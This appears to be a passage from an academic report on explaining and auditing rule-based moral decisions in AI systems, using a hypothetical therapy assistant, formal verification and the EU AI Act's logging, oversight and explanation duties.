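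Knoks and Slavkovik propose a criterion for good explanations of moral verdicts, and recommend designs that can explain and justify overall verdicts by the contributory reasons behind them. Overall verdicts are those such as "required" and "permitted". Reasons are contributory because each counts towards the verdict without settling it. An agent that can only report that its action maximised the reward does not meet this criterion. They add that most of us are satisfied when someone who serves vegan food says only that it seemed right, but we expect more from a machine.

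The sample record meets the criterion for the permitted action types. Reporting is permitted because the harm is foreseeable, and this reason defeats the privacy of the location. Following the patient's wish is permitted because the patient expressed it and nothing outranks it. But the record contains no reason for choosing between them, so it can't explain why the call was made. If the patient had not asked the assistant not to intervene, reporting would have been the only permitted type, and the record would have explained the call much better.

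Someone may also ask why foreseeable harm is a reason to report at all. Only a moral theory can answer this, but people can explain the verdict without agreeing on a theory, as with the donation to Doctors Without Borders. Explanation is harder to separate from theory when one reason takes priority over another. If a patient asks why harm outranks privacy, the record can only show that an advisor once objected to the assistant's silence. A hospital that wants to justify the ranking has to supply its own argument.

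Baum, Hermanns and Speith wanted machines to use the same arguments for deciding and for explaining, so that an explanation would give the actual reasons for a decision. They connect this with trust through the example of a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient now but would then lack the power for several likely emergencies later. Leaving to recharge may have the higher expected utility, but people who saw the robot turn away from a dying patient would stop trusting it. Even someone who agrees with the calculation might therefore not want a robot built that way. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved in ways that even experts found hard to understand. An explanation can help investigators distinguish deliberate misconduct from a malfunction.

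### Whether the recorded reason moved the system

An auditor can test whether a listed reason made a difference by removing it and running the system again. In the example, deleting "harm is foreseeable" leaves the rules on wishes and privacy. These don't conflict, so the Moral Module would permit following the wish and protecting the location, but no longer permit reporting. This shows that the harm affected what the assistant was allowed to do. The test is much less reliable for a language model's written reasoning, which may omit what determined the answer.

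The test also shows how much the duty influences the Decision-Making Module's proposals. Suppose reporting is the only permitted type, and the auditor runs the module 100 times with that instruction and 100 times without it. If the module proposes a call 95 times with the instruction and 10 times without, the duty was the main cause of the call. If the numbers are 95 and 94, the module would almost always have proposed the call anyway, perhaps because its training data contained many such calls. The record would be the same in both cases. In the second case, the duty still protects patients because the Guard is there to block the rare proposal that departs from it, but saying that the assistant called because of the duty would be misleading.

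Facts need a separate test because the classifier may label a message based on the wrong feature. An auditor could replace the threat with "I'm going to the park and will feed the ducks". If the score for foreseeable harm stays near 0.91, the classifier is probably reacting to the park. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues more generally that we need to know exactly what a system said before we can ask for its reasons. If "harm is foreseeable" actually means "the message mentions a park", the recorded argument is valid but isn't about harm.

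Such tests are harder when several reasons support the same action. If the patient had also asked for help, deleting either the harm or the request would leave the other as a reason to call. Each would then look irrelevant, so the auditor would also have to delete both at once.

### Whether a machine can act for reasons

Passing these tests shows that a fact influenced the system, but the system may still not have acted for a reason. *Making AI Intelligible* repeats an example in which John punches Peter for betraying him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason, the consideration on which he acts. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but it is not his motivating reason. The classifier's score of 0.91 explains the assistant's phone call in the same way. It is disputed whether the patient's danger can also be the assistant's motivating reason.

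Graff's dissertation concludes that motivating reasons can't be attributed to AI systems on either of the main philosophical accounts of what such reasons are, and that explaining a system's output by its reasons is therefore misleading. Graff also argues that current and foreseeable systems don't have moral reasons, because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices that give our words and actions their meaning.

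*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a system built to maximise an objective can't be governed by norms and can only imitate commitment to them. A logic-based design would escape this argument only if maximising an objective doesn't determine everything it does. GRACE seems to meet that condition in part. Its Moral Module derives the permitted types of action from rules without maximising anything, but when it permits several, another module picks one, and that module may be a pure optimiser. If the argument is right, the assistant's restraint could count as responding to a norm, but its choice between reporting and following the wish could not.

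A more generous view goes back to the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who treat reasoning as a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, a machine could take part, however complicated its network, if it could defend its claims, challenge other people's and withdraw its own when it lost the argument. GRACE can do some of this. It can display a reason and revise a rule after an objection, and Jahn and colleagues leave room for the agent to dispute the rules. But GRACE can defend a ranking only by pointing to the advisor who supplied it.

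Jahn and colleagues avoid the dispute over whether the system is a moral agent by treating it as if it were one. This is enough for an auditor, who can check whether the stated facts were true and whether they changed the outcome without settling that dispute. It is less satisfactory for patients who read the record. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that a system that explains itself can look like a responsible agent, and cites evidence that people blame AI systems for bail decisions much as they blame human judges. A message such as "I called because I was worried about you" would encourage that impression. A more accurate message would state that the hospital's rules required or permitted a report, and name the committee that approved those rules.

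*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes reason-giving in law as a tool for restraining human judgement, partly through social pressure on the decision-maker. A judge who has to publish an argument may notice that it is weak and change the decision. Social pressure has no effect on a Moral Module, although the module's rules limit the decision directly. The pressure would have to fall on the people who write and rank those rules, which is another reason to record who they are.

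### What a proof about the rules covers

Because the rules are symbolic, a program can check them against a stated requirement in every possible case. The usual tool is a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Jahn and colleagues list formal verification among GRACE's benefits and connect it with "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research programme that seeks strong guarantees from formal models of the world, written specifications and automatic checks. They give no worked example, but an older project includes one.

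In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues studied systems such as unmanned aircraft, in which a symbolic agent makes the high-level decisions. The agent has beliefs, goals, plans and an ethical policy for comparing plans when no harmless one is available. The researchers used a model checker to prove that the agent chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical of those available.

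Suppose such an aircraft has to make an emergency landing on a road or in a field. The agent believes that there are people on the road and that the field is empty but rough. If its policy ranks avoiding harm to people above avoiding damage to the aircraft, the proof guarantees that it will choose the field. The theorem remains true even if the camera has missed a family having a picnic there and the aircraft lands among them.

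The therapy rules are small enough to check by hand. Suppose the harm is foreseeable. The other two facts can each be true or false, which gives four cases:

| Patient wants no intervention | Location is sensitive | Permitted action types |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | report |
| no | yes | report |
| yes | no | report, or follow the wish |
| yes | yes | report, or follow the wish |

The requirement "if harm is foreseeable, the assistant may report it" holds in all four cases. If "may" is changed to "must", the requirement fails in two of them, and a checker would return the patient's refusal as the counterexample. An ethics board could then find the missing priority before any patient was in danger, whereas GRACE's advisor would find it only after objecting to a real decision.

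Running the check after every correction would be even more useful. The contradictory corrections discussed earlier leave the assistant with no duties at all, including the duty to report, so the checker could reject that update. Wickramarachchi and colleagues want a similar safeguard for their robots, whose stored rules may change only if certain fixed requirements still hold. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million cases, which a computer can check quickly if the rules are as simple as these.

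However, the proof gives no protection when the classifier misses a danger, and it covers only the permitted types. It doesn't show that the Decision-Making Module will report when it may do something else, or that the Guard will recognise an inadequate report. Wickramarachchi and colleagues likewise say their plans can be checked only relative to an abstract model and stated assumptions.

Engineers can estimate these other risks by testing, and Jahn and colleagues accept that some of GRACE's guarantees will be statistical. If the classifier catches 95% of real dangers, the assistant reports in 98% of the cases where it should, and the Guard wrongly blocks 1% of the reports, then about 92% of dangers lead to a report, assuming these rates are independent. The logical proof about the rules makes only one step in this process certain, but it holds for every patient, whereas the 92% estimate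 applies only to patients like those in the tests.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for such records. For systems it classifies as high-risk, Article 12 requires automatic logs of events. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system.

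These duties don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. For products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. One transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, so a therapy assistant must already tell patients that they are dealing with an AI system.

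A GRACE-style record would go well beyond the logging duty in Article 12, which is about tracing events and risks and doesn't require a system to record moral reasons or use symbolic rules. A single neural network that logs its inputs and outputs could probably comply. The record would help more with Articles 13 and 14, since a clinician who sees that a decision rests on a doubtful fact can better judge whether to overrule it.

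Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

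The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before December 2027.

The therapy patient may have no such right even then. If the assistant is high-risk only because it is a medical device, it falls outside Annex III and so outside Article 86. Lawyers could also dispute whether a call the assistant made by itself was a decision by the hospital. The patient might do better under the EU's data protection law. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient answer. Readable rules suit that standard well, but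 the classifier's weights don't, because they are such a formula.

Learning from correction also raises the legal question of whether many small changes can add up to a significant one. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An assistant launched in 2027 could learn dozens of new moral rules by 2029. Each would be a small edit to a list, but together they could change how the assistant treats patients as much as a redesign would.

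### Whether people can use the record

A readable record lets people dispute specific parts of a decision. Suppose an assistant calls the police over a patient's threat. A patient who was quoting a song can dispute that there was a threat, while one who meant it but wanted to be left alone can object that the system gave that wish no priority. A third might accept both the fact and the priorities but object that the assistant should have called a crisis team instead. *The Case Against Explainability* points out that reasons are valuable even when no appeal is possible, as with Supreme Court decisions, because they give the public something specific to criticise. Reasons are valuable here for the same purpose, since a police visit can't be undone.

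Jahn and colleagues plan studies with human overseers but have published none, so the closest evidence comes from simpler systems. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues tested explanations for a system that advised on managing diabetes. Some participants saw the rule behind each piece of advice, some saw similar examples, and others saw no explanation. The rules slightly improved how well people understood the system. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

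The researchers suggest that the explanations covered only a single decision and not the rationale behind it. The sample record has the same limitation, since it shows that harm outranks privacy but not why. The result is also a warning for human oversight under the AI Act, where overseers are expected to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. A clinician who sees a tidy chain from fact to rule to action may be less likely to ask whether the fact is true.

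Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied contesting more directly, with 267 people and an imaginary loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. They measured how fair the procedure seemed, which doesn't show whether it would help anyone overturn a bad decision.

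A study of GRACE would need to measure whether objections succeed. Researchers could show patients and clinicians 100 records, 20 of which contain a false fact or a wrong priority, and count the errors each group finds and the sound decisions it challenges. Half of the participants could see only the message and the action, while the rest see the whole record. If the first half found as many errors as the second, the readable rules would help auditors but not the people affected by the decisions.
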